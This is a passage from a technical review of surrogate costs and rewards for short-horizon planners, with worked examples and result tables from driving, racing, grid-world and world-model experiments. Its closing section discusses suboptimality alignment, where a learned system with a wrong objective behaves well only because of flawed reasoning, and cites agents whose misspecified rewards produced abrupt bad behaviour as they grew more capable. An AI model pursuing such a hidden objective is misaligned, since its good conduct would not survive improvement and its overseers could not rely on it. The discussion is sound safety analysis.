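$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2.$$

From $s=-1.5$, moving at full speed takes the planner through these points:

| $s$ | −1.5 | −0.875 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.625 | 2 |
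|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D(s)$ | 15.3 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The route to the goal goes down one side of the parabola and up the other, so the distance to the goal rises before it falls. Every five-action plan that moves ends further from the goal than it started. The best plan is therefore to do nothing, and because that leaves the state unchanged, it remains the best plan at every later step. The same happens from any start between −1.5 and −1. If the actions can also lower $s$, the planner lowers it to about −1.71 and stops there.

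If the planner aims for the points in the table one after another, it reaches the goal in six plans with the same model and search, because each point is within reach of a five-action plan. A longer horizon would also help. From $s=-1.5$, a plan of 17 actions can reach $s=0.625$, where the distance is 14.9, so moving finally looks better than staying.

Liu and colleagues build on this idea with *Anchored Planning*, which takes its nearer targets from recordings. It looks for a recorded stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal, then aims for the image five actions into that stretch. The encoder, model and search do not change. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 128 episodes per task and goals 100 to 150 actions away.

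| Task | Final goal, 30 search rounds | Nearer target, 2 search rounds | Nearer target, 30 search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (move a cube) | 7.0% | 26.6% | 46.9% |
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 2.3% | 8.6% | 69.5% |
| Reacher (position a two-joint arm) | 25.8% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| TwoRoom (go through a door) | 1.6% | 19.5% | 46.9% |
| Mean | 9.2% | 29.9% | 59.8% |

Two rounds of search with the nearer target beat thirty rounds with the final goal on every task, so too little search was not the main problem. On PushT, the robot's behaviour fits the proof well. All 89 successful runs with the nearer target moved away from the goal at some point, and 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal stopped moving. On Reacher, none of the failures stopped moving, so the final-goal score must also lead to bad plans in other ways.

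The nearer target, which came from thousands of recorded episodes, gave the planner information that the final goal did not. The method also used the number of actions the original recording took to get from start to goal. In a version that chose among recorded actions, success fell from 83.8% to 9.6% when the method no longer looked for shorter stretches of recording as the run went on.

Someone who favors repairing the planner could argue that this experiment changed only the terminal cost. Distance to the goal only approximates the cost of reaching it. On the parabola, a terminal cost that counted the remaining actions would have sent the planner straight to the goal. On this view, Liu and colleagues replaced a bad approximation of the value function with a better one.

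A supporter of redesigning the cost can answer that many designers would specify distance to the goal as the cost. In the proof, the planner ends at a distance of 15.3 when it minimises that distance and at 0 when it minimises something else. The nearer target also moves during the run and is not derived from the Bellman equation. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the recorded image five actions ahead. Its predictions were closer to the recordings than the retrieved images were, but using them as targets gave a slightly lower mean success rate, 55.7%. The more accurate target therefore did not produce better rollouts, and a surrogate should be judged by the rollouts it produces.

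Both descriptions are accurate, because a terminal cost is one kind of guiding cost. The result supports changing the part of the guiding cost that applies at the end of the plan, but it doesn't show whether changing the stage cost can achieve more.

### Better endings and better routes

Two other experiments with the same model changed the terminal cost to bring it closer to a value function. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that in the two-room arena, the distance between encoded images stopped rising once the real distance passed about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond 120. A planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. This may also explain his earlier puzzling result that the least accurate model was best at reaching distant goals. Across four models, success at those goals was higher when encoded distances tracked real ones more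 closely.

Singh then trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two images were and used that estimate as the terminal cost. Success at distant goals rose from 26% to 98%. A terminal cost based on the dot's position, which Singh estimated from the encoded image, measured distance far more accurately but reached only 88%. It did not account for the wall between the rooms, while the step estimate was 24% higher for pairs of points on opposite sides of the wall.

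With a second, less accurate model, the order reversed, with the estimate of steps at 34% and position at 70%. Singh attributes this to the predicted images differing too much from the real images the network was trained on. A terminal cost has to be accurate for the states the model predicts, so the model's errors within the horizon can make it inaccurate.

You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, measured distance by the shortest chain of similar recorded images between two points. They also replaced the model's predictions with the simulator's own, which separates the effects of the terminal cost and the model. These are the success rates for the most distant goals, with 100 episodes per task:

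| Task | Direct distance, learned model | Direct distance, exact predictions | Chain distance, learned model | Chain distance, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

Perfect predictions barely helped when the terminal cost was poor. On Cube, they added 7 points with the direct distance and 24 with the chain distance. With the direct distance, searching four times as many candidate plans added at most 3.2 points on any task. Even with perfect predictions, planning with the chain distance failed on most PushT episodes. You et al. suggest that the chain distance doesn't capture the effect of contact, since a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one holding it.

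These are strong results for terminal costs, but neither experiment tried changing the cost along the path, as Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) did in *Traj-LeWM*. They point out, as in the two-path proof, that an endpoint score cannot distinguish between plans with the same endpoint. They trained a network to assign lower costs to expert paths than to distorted or failed ones, and applied it to the whole predicted path. With the same trained model, success averaged 89.0% over four tasks with the endpoint score, 80.3% with the path cost and 93.5% with both.

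The path cost also helped where Sorg and colleagues' argument would predict. Huang and colleagues looked at pairs of plans, one successful and one not, for which the model had badly mispredicted the endpoint. Adding the path cost ranked the successful plan first 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often on three of the tasks, and slightly less often on PushT. However, the endpoint score was still the direct distance, so the path cost may have made up for a poor terminal cost as well as for the model's errors. Huang and colleagues did not combine the path cost with a better terminal cost.

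## Whether a surrogate holds for new starting states and new scenarios

Jain and colleagues first tested each of their motorway surrogates on the same starting state they had tuned it on. A cost tuned that way could fail when the starting state changes, or when the scenario changes, which includes the wind, the track and the other drivers. The crosswind example shows how a surrogate can keep working after one kind of change but fail after the other.

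### The same surrogate in a different wind

In that example, the planner's model omits a steady wind of 1 per step, and the surrogate compensates by shifting the target 2 upwind. This lowers the long-run cost per step from 5 to 1 from any starting position.

Suppose the wind changes to $w$ and nobody retunes the surrogate. The planner still steers by $u = -x/2 - 1$, so the car moves to

$$x' = \tfrac{x}{2} - 1 + w .$$

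Planning with the surrogate settles at $x = 2(w-1)$ with $u = -w$, which gives a true cost of $4(w-1)^2 + w^2$ per step. Planning with the true cost gives $5w^2$ per step.

| Wind | Cost per step, planning with true cost | Cost per step, planning with surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as strong ($w = 2$) | 20 | 8 |
| As in tuning ($w = 1$) | 5 | 1 |
| Half as strong ($w = 0.5$) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| None ($w = 0$) | 0 | 4 |
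| Reversed ($w = -1$) | 5 | 17 |

When the wind reverses, the correction pushes the car the same way as the wind, and the car ends up 4 from the middle. When the wind stops, the correction holds the car 2 off-centre even though there is no wind to offset. The surrogate still beats the true cost when the wind blows harder from the original side, and it does so for any $w$ above one half.

This suggests that a surrogate carries over as long as the planner's error stays roughly the same, though that rule still needs testing. In this example, the error only has to keep its direction and at least half its size. The rule also explains why the starting position doesn't matter here, since the model omits the same wind everywhere. The starting position does matter in the slow-truck example, because the surrogate wrongly makes a car change lanes if the car catches up with the truck just before the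 task ends.

A fixed surrogate tuned on a range of winds captures at most part of the possible saving. If the surrogate's offset is $c$, the average long-run cost is $\mathbb{E}[(2w-c)^2 + w^2]$, which is lowest at $c = 2\,\mathbb{E}[w]$. The saving over the true cost is then $4(\mathbb{E}[w])^2$. If the wind blows equally hard and equally often from each side, the best fixed offset is zero, which is the true cost, even though the planner's wind model is as wrong as before. A cost that depended on the wind could set $c = 2w$ each time and keep the whole saving.

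### New starts on the simulated motorway

To test surrogates on new starting states, Jain and colleagues drew initial positions and speeds for each of their three scenarios from a bell curve centred on the original start. They searched for the surrogate with the lowest average true cost over some of these starts, then tested it on 24 others. They repeated this 10 times.

In the lane-change and merging scenarios, a surrogate tuned on a single start beat the true cost on unseen starts. Tuning on more starts slightly lowered the average test cost and made the results more consistent, but raised the cost on the training starts. So tuning on one start had overfit to it somewhat, but not enough to lose the advantage on other starts.

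The replanning scenario, in which another driver has not yet chosen a lane, was harder. Surrogates tuned on fewer than five starting states occasionally beat the true cost but often did worse. Those tuned on more than five consistently did better.

The rule may explain this. In the lane-change scenario, a five-step plan from any nearby start leaves out most of the benefit of overtaking, so the error hardly changes. In the replanning scenario, maintaining speed helps only if the other driver moves over before the car gets too close, which depends on the car's initial speed and distance. A surrogate tuned on one start may therefore make the car wait too long when it starts closer. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they advise tuning on starts that cover the range the car will encounter.

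No surrogate was tested in a new scenario. For the windy versions of the three scenarios, the search was run again with the wind already blowing, so nobody knows how the still-air surrogates would have done. The lane-change surrogate looks vulnerable to different traffic. The true cost does not depend on which lane the car is in, but the surrogate penalises staying in the centre of the lane, which pushes the car to move over. The penalty would remain on an empty road, where there is nothing to overtake.

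### A penalty that follows the model's errors

Sorg and colleagues moved surrogates between scenarios, using two more worlds for their foraging bird. In both, the bird can see where the worm is and plans with unlimited look-ahead, and one move in ten fails at random. Its learned model is wrong about one part of each world.

In the Dark Room world, two adjoining squares are dark, and the bird's location sensor gives the same reading in both. The model cannot represent which one the bird is in. With the true reward, the bird keeps entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, because the model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

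In the Windy world, a fan in one square always blows away from the worm. Moves from that square fail 95% of the time, and the fan pushes the bird back. The model treats the bird's next location as independent of the worm's location, so it misses this pattern. With the true reward, the bird keeps trying to push past the fan. In both worlds, it would do better to take the longer route.

The surrogate had three adjustable weights: one on eating, one on the model's recent errors and one on novelty. To measure the errors, the bird compares each outcome with the probability that the model gave it. The error $\delta$ is 1 minus that probability if the outcome happened, and minus the probability if it did not. A running average $\mu$ follows these errors:

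$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.1\,(\delta - \mu).$$

The penalty depends on the square of $\mu$, which helps separate the effects of a wrong model from those of bad luck. If the model correctly gives a move a 90% chance of success, the error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. At the fan, suppose the model predicts that the bird is equally likely to be pushed left or right. While the worm stays put, the fan pushes the bird the same way almost every time, so the error is repeatedly 0.5. After ten such pushes, $\mu$ has risen from 0 to 0.33.

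Every model is poor at first, so a penalty on errors alone might stop the bird from exploring. The novelty bonus rewards actions the bird has rarely tried and fades as the bird gains experience.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights in each of the two worlds, then also used each set of weights in the other world. The table gives worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

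| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| True reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best surrogate for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best surrogate for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Surrogate with rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that takes the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each surrogate did almost as well in the other world as the surrogate tuned there. The two searches found similar weights, with about −0.97 on model error in both, and rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made little difference. In Dark Room, a bird that remembered which side it had entered by could walk straight through, so the last row is not quite an upper limit on performance there.

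The surrogate still works in new scenarios because it penalises the fault rather than the place where the fault occurs. Penalising the two dark squares by position might have worked equally well in Dark Room, but it would not have kept the bird away from the fan. In the crosswind example, a penalty on position corresponds to a fixed offset of 2, while a penalty on model error corresponds to an offset that changes with the wind. McKinnon and Schoellig's off-road robot is an intermediate case because it learned from its planner's actual errors but recorded them by position along one path. It would have to learn again on a new path.

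Sorg and colleagues call their transfer result small and preliminary, which seems right. Both worlds have only a few squares, and in both the solution is to take a detour. If the only route to the worm led past the fan, the same penalty could keep the bird from trying to reach it.

Rewards that score outcomes can also remain useful after some changes that make a fixed set of moves fail. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to supply rewards to agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds. In one world, the agents had to find out which of three objects was worth collecting. The researchers then changed the controls so that left became right and up became down. The learned reward could still train new agents because it scored changes in the agent's situation rather than the actions themselves. Two methods that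 passed on a trained policy did poorly after the change. With the original controls, one of those methods had done better than the learned reward, since a new agent can use a policy immediately but needs time to learn from a reward.

A learned reward can also pick up regularities that will not last. In another of their worlds, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, and the reward began to discourage agents from the object that was currently better a few episodes before each swap. This helped the agents adapt, but the discouragement would be mistimed if the swaps came at other times.

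### Costs that depend on the road ahead

Rickenbach and colleagues went further by letting the cost change with the track in ZipMPC, the racing system whose short-horizon planner nearly matched a long-horizon one on its training track. At each step, a neural network receives the car's speed, heading and distance from the centre line, along with the curvature of the track ahead over the long-horizon planner's full horizon. It uses these to adjust the cost weights for each step of the short plan.

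In training, both planners start from the same random state, and the network's error is the difference between the first few steps of their plans. The training method backpropagates this error through the short planner's optimisation to the network. The network does not receive the car's position along the track, because it could then fit its corrections to that particular track. It learned to pull the car in opposite directions before right-hand and left-hand bends.

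Rickenbach and colleagues then tried the trained network on two new tracks, one shorter and one longer, with no bend sharper than those in training. They used a simple car model that ignores tyre slip and a more realistic one that includes tyre forces. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the two hand-tuned planners the learned cost closed.

| Car model and track | Short plan, hand-tuned | Short plan, learned cost | Long plan, hand-tuned | Gap closed |
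|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, training track | 9.09 s | 8.39 s | 8.29 s | 87% |
| Simple, new track 1 | 6.89 s | 6.31 s | 6.27 s | 94% |
| Simple, new track 2 | 9.54 s | 8.82 s | 8.79 s | 96% |
| Tyre forces, training track | 20.36 s | 12.82 s | 9.89 s | 72% |
| Tyre forces, new track 1 | 15.12 s | 12.00 s | 8.72 s | 49% |
| Tyre forces, new track 2 | 17.74 s | 15.12 s | 10.25 s | 35% |

With the simple model, the learned cost kept its full advantage over the hand-tuned cost on new tracks. With a model that included tyre forces, it still beat the hand-tuned cost on every track, but it lost much of its advantage on the new ones. One possible reason is that the researchers kept the version of the network with the best lap on the training track, which can favour that track. Another is that the best line for a sliding car depends on how fast the car is turning and slipping sideways, and the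 network's inputs include neither.

They also ran the network, without retraining, on a real car at 1/28 scale, which changes the dynamics as well as the setting. With a 10-step plan and the hand-tuned cost, the car got stuck in the third corner. With the learned cost, it completed the lap and beat the 25-step planner, partly because its plans took less time to compute. The evidence is a few recorded laps, so it shows that the transfer can work but not how reliably.

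A planner whose cost depends on the road needs to have the road in view. Trisovic and colleagues extended ZipMPC to a car that relies on its own camera, which can lose sight of bends and obstacles. On 100 hard obstacle layouts, a version of ZipMPC adapted for obstacles completed no laps. Training it to imitate a teacher that stays within its field of view raised the completion rate only to 4%. Marking which inputs were real observations, and having the network read them in sequence, raised the rate to 46%. Adding a memory of earlier camera images raised it to 94%.

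The full system also completed every lap on 100 new, easier track layouts. On the two new tracks with reported lap times, it was never more than 0.03 seconds slower than the long-horizon teacher.

Trisovic and colleagues also trained a larger network to copy the teacher's steering and throttle directly from the same inputs. It crashed on 89 of 100 layouts, while the planner with the learned cost completed the lap on 99 of them and stopped safely on the other. They attribute the difference to the planner, which still enforces the limits of the track when the network's cost is slightly wrong. This is a good reason to learn a cost instead of the actions if the car will meet new scenarios.

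The obstacles were always to the left or right of the track's centre line, so the car's two ways around them were seldom equally good.

### Two ways past an obstacle

An obstacle in the middle can defeat a learned cost even when every training example is good. Suppose, in an invented case, that a sideways pull of 0.6 to the left takes the car safely past, a pull of 0.6 to the right does too, and any pull weaker than 0.3 leads to a crash. The expert passes on each side half the time. If $h$ is the network's output and training minimises its squared distance from the expert's choices, the average error is

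$$\tfrac12(h-0.6)^2 + \tfrac12(h+0.6)^2 = h^2 + 0.36 .$$

The minimum is at $h = 0$, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. If the expert passes on the left a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the output is $0.6(2\alpha - 1)$, and the car crashes for any $\alpha$ between one quarter and three quarters. Zhang makes the general point in *ZipDrift* that training on squared error produces the average of the examples, which lies between the two good sets of costs.

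In Zhang's simulated overtaking task, 53% of situations had safe pulls on both sides of a range that caused crashes. A network trained on the average of the good pulls crashed in 43% of such test situations, compared with 56% for the hand-tuned cost without correction.

Imitating an expert works much better if the expert is consistent. Zhang trained a ZipMPC-style network on an expert that always took the better side, and the network crashed in 0.5% of test situations. The crash rate was 4.5% with an expert whose search began from a single starting plan, as in an ordinary ZipMPC set-up, and 16.5% with an expert that settled near-ties at random. Near-ties are common here, so a small inconsistency in the expert can cause many more crashes.

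Jain and colleagues' search would reject a cost that steers into the obstacle, because rollouts with that cost would score badly. But a fixed cost may have to favour the same side of the obstacle in every situation.

ZipDrift can still take either option because its second network, the critic, selects from several proposed corrections. Zhang compared ZipDrift with other methods on 1,000 new situations.

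| Source of the cost correction | Crashes, all situations | Crashes, situations with two good sides |
|---|---|---|
| None (hand-tuned cost) | 28.3% | 50.6% |
| Network imitating a consistent expert | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Critic's choice of 8 random corrections | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Critic's choice of 8 from a mixture density network | 0.76% | 1.1% |
| Critic's choice of 8 from ZipDrift | 0.74% | 0.9% |

A mixture density network is an older method that outputs a blend of several bell curves, so it can also represent two separate answers. It did as well as ZipDrift, so the benefit seems to come from keeping both answers and choosing between them, not from how ZipDrift generates them. However, ZipDrift's single proposals were better. In a further test without selection, they crashed in 8.7% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the mixture density network.

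ZipDrift's crash rate fell to 0.46% with eight proposals but rose to 1.12% with 64, because the critic underestimates the cost of some bad corrections and a larger set of proposals is more likely to contain one. Searching longer for a surrogate in an imperfect simulator carries the same risk, since a longer search is more likely to find a cost function that scores well because of the simulator's errors.

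All of these tests used a straight road and one other car at constant speed, with positions and speeds from the same ranges as in training, so they are strong evidence about new starting states but weak evidence about new scenarios. ZipDrift also chose its correction once and held it for 2.4 seconds. If it chose again at every step, as ZipMPC does, the car might switch which side it tries to pass on.

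### Checking a surrogate before relying on it

If a surrogate depends on the planner's error staying about the same, the designer can sometimes monitor that error while the car drives. In the crosswind example, the difference between the measured position and the model's prediction is exactly $w$. The controller could use the surrogate while the recent average of $w$ is above one half and the true cost otherwise. A designer who can measure the wind this well could also add it to the model, so monitoring is more useful for faults that are easier to detect than to repair.

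Where the error varies, the surrogate has to depend on whatever makes it vary, and the training has to cover the range. To check this, a designer can hold out whole scenarios, such as a track or a wind direction, as well as starting states. Comparing the surrogate with the true cost in each scenario separately also helps, because a good average can hide a bad scenario. Suppose the wind blows from the usual side nine days in ten and reverses on the tenth. The crosswind surrogate has a cost of 17 on the tenth day, but its average is still only 2.6 per step, compared with 5 for the true cost.

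None of the new racetracks had a sharper bend than the training track, so the results provide little evidence of how well the surrogate works on sharper bends. A controller can at least detect that a bend is outside the training range and slow down or switch to a longer plan.

The number of tests matters too. A surrogate that fails from one start in ten still has an 8% chance of passing 24 random starts without a failure. Zhang found that even a test on 200 situations could be misleading. ZipDrift never crashed on the original test set, where each of five trained networks was run on the same 200 situations, for 1,000 runs in total. In 29 of 1,000 new situations, it crashed with at least one of the networks. A random sample of 200 from those 1,000 would miss all 29 only about once in 700 draws. Zhang concludes that the original set was simply favourable. Because that is so unlikely by chance,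 decisions made while developing the method may also have come to suit that set, which is a reason to keep some situations unused until the end.

A change in the true cost also calls for a new surrogate, and an ordinary search would have to start again to find it. *A Hierarchical Surrogate Model for Efficient Multi-Task Parameter Learning in Closed-Loop Control* (Hirt, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids some of this work by learning how the system moves under different planner weights and calculating the cost from the predicted movement. When the evaluation cost changed for a simulated pole on a cart, the method reused what it had learned and found good weights faster than a search from scratch. A change in the wind would make the old data less useful, because the system would move differently under the same weights.

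## What happens when the planner improves

A designer may also improve the planner itself, using a faster computer to make longer plans or more data to build a better model. The true cost remains the right measure, but a surrogate can lose its advantage because it compensates for the faults of one particular planner.

### A longer plan behind the truck

In the example where the truck turns off after one to six steps, the two-step planner averaged 3.50 with the true cost and 2.67 with the surrogate, which assigns 2 instead of 1 to each step behind the truck. If the planner instead looks 15 steps ahead and correctly predicts when the truck will leave, the true cost makes it wait for trucks that are about to leave and overtake the rest, which gives the optimal average of 2.50. With the surrogate, two steps behind a truck still cost 4 and changing lane costs 3, so the car overtakes a truck that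 will leave after two steps, even though the true cost of waiting is only 2. The surrogate's average stays at 2.67, which is now worse than the average with the true cost.

Four steps of look-ahead are enough for this reversal, because four steps behind a truck add up to a penalty of 4 even under the true cost function. The surrogate performs no worse than before, but it prevents the car from benefiting from the better planner.

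The same arithmetic applies to other horizons. Behind a truck that stays put, a planner with horizon $K$ adds up $K$ charges of $c$, so it changes lane only if $cK > 3$, that is, if $c > 3/K$. A planner that can predict the truck's whole stay of $r$ steps changes lane if $cr > 3$. Any charge high enough for the first planner therefore makes the second overtake every truck that stays $K$ steps or more, including those worth waiting for.

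| Horizon the surrogate was made for | Charge must exceed | Charge used | 15-step planner overtakes trucks that stay | Its average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 step or more | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 steps or more | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 steps or more | 2.50 |

The shorter the original horizon, the more needless lane changes the surrogate causes in a planner with a long horizon. Using the value function as the terminal cost avoids this problem because the correct value function does not depend on the horizon.

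### Repairing one fault at a time

Improving the planner can also make the car drive worse. In the crosswind example, the surrogate moved the target 2 to windward to make up for both a one-step plan and a model without the wind. If the designer adds the wind to the model but keeps the surrogate, the planner minimises $(x+u+1+2)^2 + u^2$ and steers by $u = -(x+3)/2$. The car then settles at $x = -1$, at a true cost of 2 per step. Before the change, it settled in the middle of the lane at a true cost of 1 per step.

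The table gives the long-run true cost per step for each combination of repairs, along with the offset that would be best for that planner.

| Planner | True cost | Surrogate with offset 2 | Best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no wind in model | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlimited horizon, no wind in model | 3.62 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| One step, wind in model | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlimited horizon, wind in model | 1 | 5 | 0 |

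With only a longer horizon, the surrogate performs nearly as well as before. With only a better model, the surrogate and the true cost perform equally well. Making both changes exactly reverses the original results, so the true cost beats the surrogate. The best offset shrinks as the planner's faults disappear, so a designer who retuned it after each repair would end up with the true cost.

None of this contradicts the guarantee that the best surrogate does at least as well as the true cost. That guarantee covers the surrogate only in the agent for which the designer chose it.

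Gros and Zanon's modified stage cost works at any horizon, but only with the model it corrects. Their correction would charge the van 11 for the side road, because the map leaves out the closed bridge. Suppose the main road costs 15 instead of 4, so the side road is better. With the old map, the van compares 11 with 15 and takes the side road. If someone corrects the map, the terminal cost adds the 10 for the bridge that the modified charge already includes. The van then compares 21 with 15 and takes the main road.

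A surrogate that responds to the planner's errors may adjust by itself as the planner improves. Sorg and colleagues penalised their foraging bird for going where its model had recently been wrong. With a correct model and enough experience, the penalty and the novelty bonus would both nearly vanish, leaving little besides the reward for eating. They did not test this by giving the bird a better model partway through.

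### Rewards passed from one learner to another

Direct tests with planners are scarce. Sorg and colleagues searched for new weights at every planning depth, so their experiment does not show how a reward tuned for a short look-ahead would perform with a longer one. In the closest test on the simulated motorway, Jain and colleagues combined a surrogate with a learned terminal cost. This narrowed the surrogate's lead over the true cost but did not reverse it.

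Agents that learn by trial and error provide more evidence. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a version of the grid world in which a thirsty agent cannot eat. The true score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Each candidate reward assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards while varying the discount factor or the learning rate, and on 107 rewards with four learning algorithms.

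The discount factor is this experiment's closest equivalent to a planning horizon. At a factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, while at 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths. Booth and colleagues ranked the reward functions by true score at each discount factor and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

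| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs at a discount factor of 0.8, the agent's average score was between 87,000 and 102,000. At 0.99, it was between 5,000 and 20,000, so the more far-sighted agent did far worse with the same reward. With another reward, the agent scored 232,055 using the DDQN algorithm and 107 using A2C.

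The correlations probably overstate the problem, because each score in the rankings averages only ten runs and random variation between runs pushes correlations towards zero. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, over 1,000 runs each. The reward chosen for the setting did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. But all these results come from one small grid world, and changing the discount factor affects how fast an agent learns as well as how far ahead it looks. For two of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO, the true score was the best of the 107 rewards.

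Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when both were used with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Even a small change in a learner can alter which reward is best. In the example where an agent can eat worms or use them to catch fish, Sorg varied how often the agent acted at random. With more random actions, an agent carrying a worm to the pond was more likely to eat it on the way. As a result, the best reward switched from favouring worms to favouring fish only at longer lifetimes.

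However, Zheng and colleagues learned a reward by training actor-critic agents and found that it also helped agents that used Q-learning and agents with four additional diagonal moves. They learned the reward over many lifetimes with varying tasks, which probably made it less dependent on how a particular agent learned. These experiments also used small grid worlds, and the new agents were different from the original ones but not clearly better.

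*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows theoretically that if a computer cannot tell from someone's behaviour whether their reward includes potential-based shaping, the reward it infers may fail at another discount factor, even a similar one. The intermediate terms of the telescoping sum cancel only if the planner uses the discount factor $\gamma$ that the shaping was made for. If it uses $\gamma'$, a multiple of $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi$ remains at every state along the way. Shaping that has no effect on the best policy at $\gamma$ can therefore change the best policy at $\gamma'$.

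### Searching for a reward or planning further

Designers with a faster computer can plan further ahead with the true cost function, or use some of the extra computation to find a better surrogate. Sorg's thesis mostly left accounting for the computation needed for that search to future work, but *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) included it.

They call it *weak mitigation* when some other reward makes a given agent earn more true reward than the true reward itself does, however much work it takes to find. *Strong mitigation* requires the search to be worth its cost. Let $A_\theta$ be a planner with settings $\theta$, such as its depth, and let $C$ be a second program that looks for a good reward while the planner works. If $U$ is the expected true reward and $\tau$ the computing time allowed per decision, strong mitigation means that

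$$\max_{\theta:\;\mathrm{time}(C,A_\theta)\le\tau} U(C,A_\theta) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\;\mathrm{time}(A_\theta)\le\tau} U(A_\theta).$$

On the left, the time is split between planning and searching for a reward, while on the right, all of it is spent planning with the true reward.

In their nested design, the second program is called the critic. At each step, the critic gives the planner a reward function, the planner chooses an action based on it, and the critic receives the resulting true reward. Because a reward function's effect may take many steps to appear, some critics keep one for a while before trying another. Others use the gradient method of Sorg and colleagues to adjust the reward function in the direction that increases the true reward.

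In most of the tests, the nested agent did better when time was short and the ordinary planner did better when there was more of it. These are the approximate crossover points when the planner received a model instead of learning one:

| Task | Nested agent better below |
|---|---|
| Small foraging world, planning 3 to 11 steps ahead | 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
| Larger foraging world with pits, sampled plans | 8 milliseconds |
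| Foraging world with dark rooms the model misrepresents | 2 milliseconds |
| Taxi that collects and delivers a passenger | 4 milliseconds |

In the small foraging world, the ordinary planner became optimal at a depth of 11, so a surrogate could not improve on it. When the planner had to learn its model in the two larger foraging worlds, the nested agent outperformed it at every setting tested. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that encouraged exploration, which helped the planner learn its model faster.

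In the taxi task, the critic had to be able to choose a different reward for each situation, and it learned to set intermediate goals that a shallow planner could reach. A critic that looked for a single reward did badly because none of the 36 available rewards was much use for the whole journey. The critic that set intermediate goals also did badly when the planner was still learning its model, possibly because the planner's behaviour kept changing.

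The largest test was Othello, on 6-by-6 and 8-by-8 boards. The critic adjusted one weight for each square, and each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. At the deepest setting, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as the ordinary planner with the same depth and number of simulated games. But with equal computing time it still won more, because it could play better than the ordinary planner even with a shallower search.

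These comparisons favour the nested agent in one respect, because its rewards could use information that the ordinary planner lacked. The rewards could include the distance to the food in the small foraging world and reflect the value of holding each square in Othello. A designer could have included the same information in a terminal cost, but Bratman and colleagues did not compare the nested agent with a planner that had one.

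They also note that weak mitigation can be enough if an agent uses the same reward for a long time. Jain and colleagues run their 85 test drives before the car goes on the road, and planning with the resulting surrogate takes no longer than planning with the true cost. A new planner shortens the time that this work stays useful, because the designer has to test the surrogate again and perhaps repeat the search.

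### When good behaviour depends on a limitation

AI safety researchers have described the same dependence in systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers training that produces a system that plans towards some objective. Training selects systems by their results, so it may select one whose objective differs from the designer's. In *suboptimality alignment*, a system has the wrong objective but behaves well because of a flaw in its reasoning.

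The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans the room. If it later gets a better model of the world, it will stop cleaning. A similar problem can arise without a false belief, if the robot knows only a simple, harmless way to pursue its objective and then discovers a more complicated, harmful one.

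The crosswind controller comes close to this definition. Its cost function favours driving off-centre, and it stays in the middle only because its horizon is short and its model omits wind. But its designer chose the cost to suit known limits and can read it, whereas training may produce an objective that nobody has examined.

The paper also gives a reason to expect such objectives. With a useful substitute goal selected in advance, the system doesn't have to work out at every decision how its actions serve the original one. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing a toe without calculating how the injury would affect their chances of reproducing twenty years later. The substitute works only while its connection to the original goal is stable.

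In 2022, researchers reported that some agents with misspecified rewards changed their behaviour abruptly once they became capable enough, and the true reward fell sharply. Unlike the surrogates discussed here, those rewards had not been tuned against the true reward. A tuned surrogate at least has a record of good results with one planner, and the designer can use the true cost to check it with the next.

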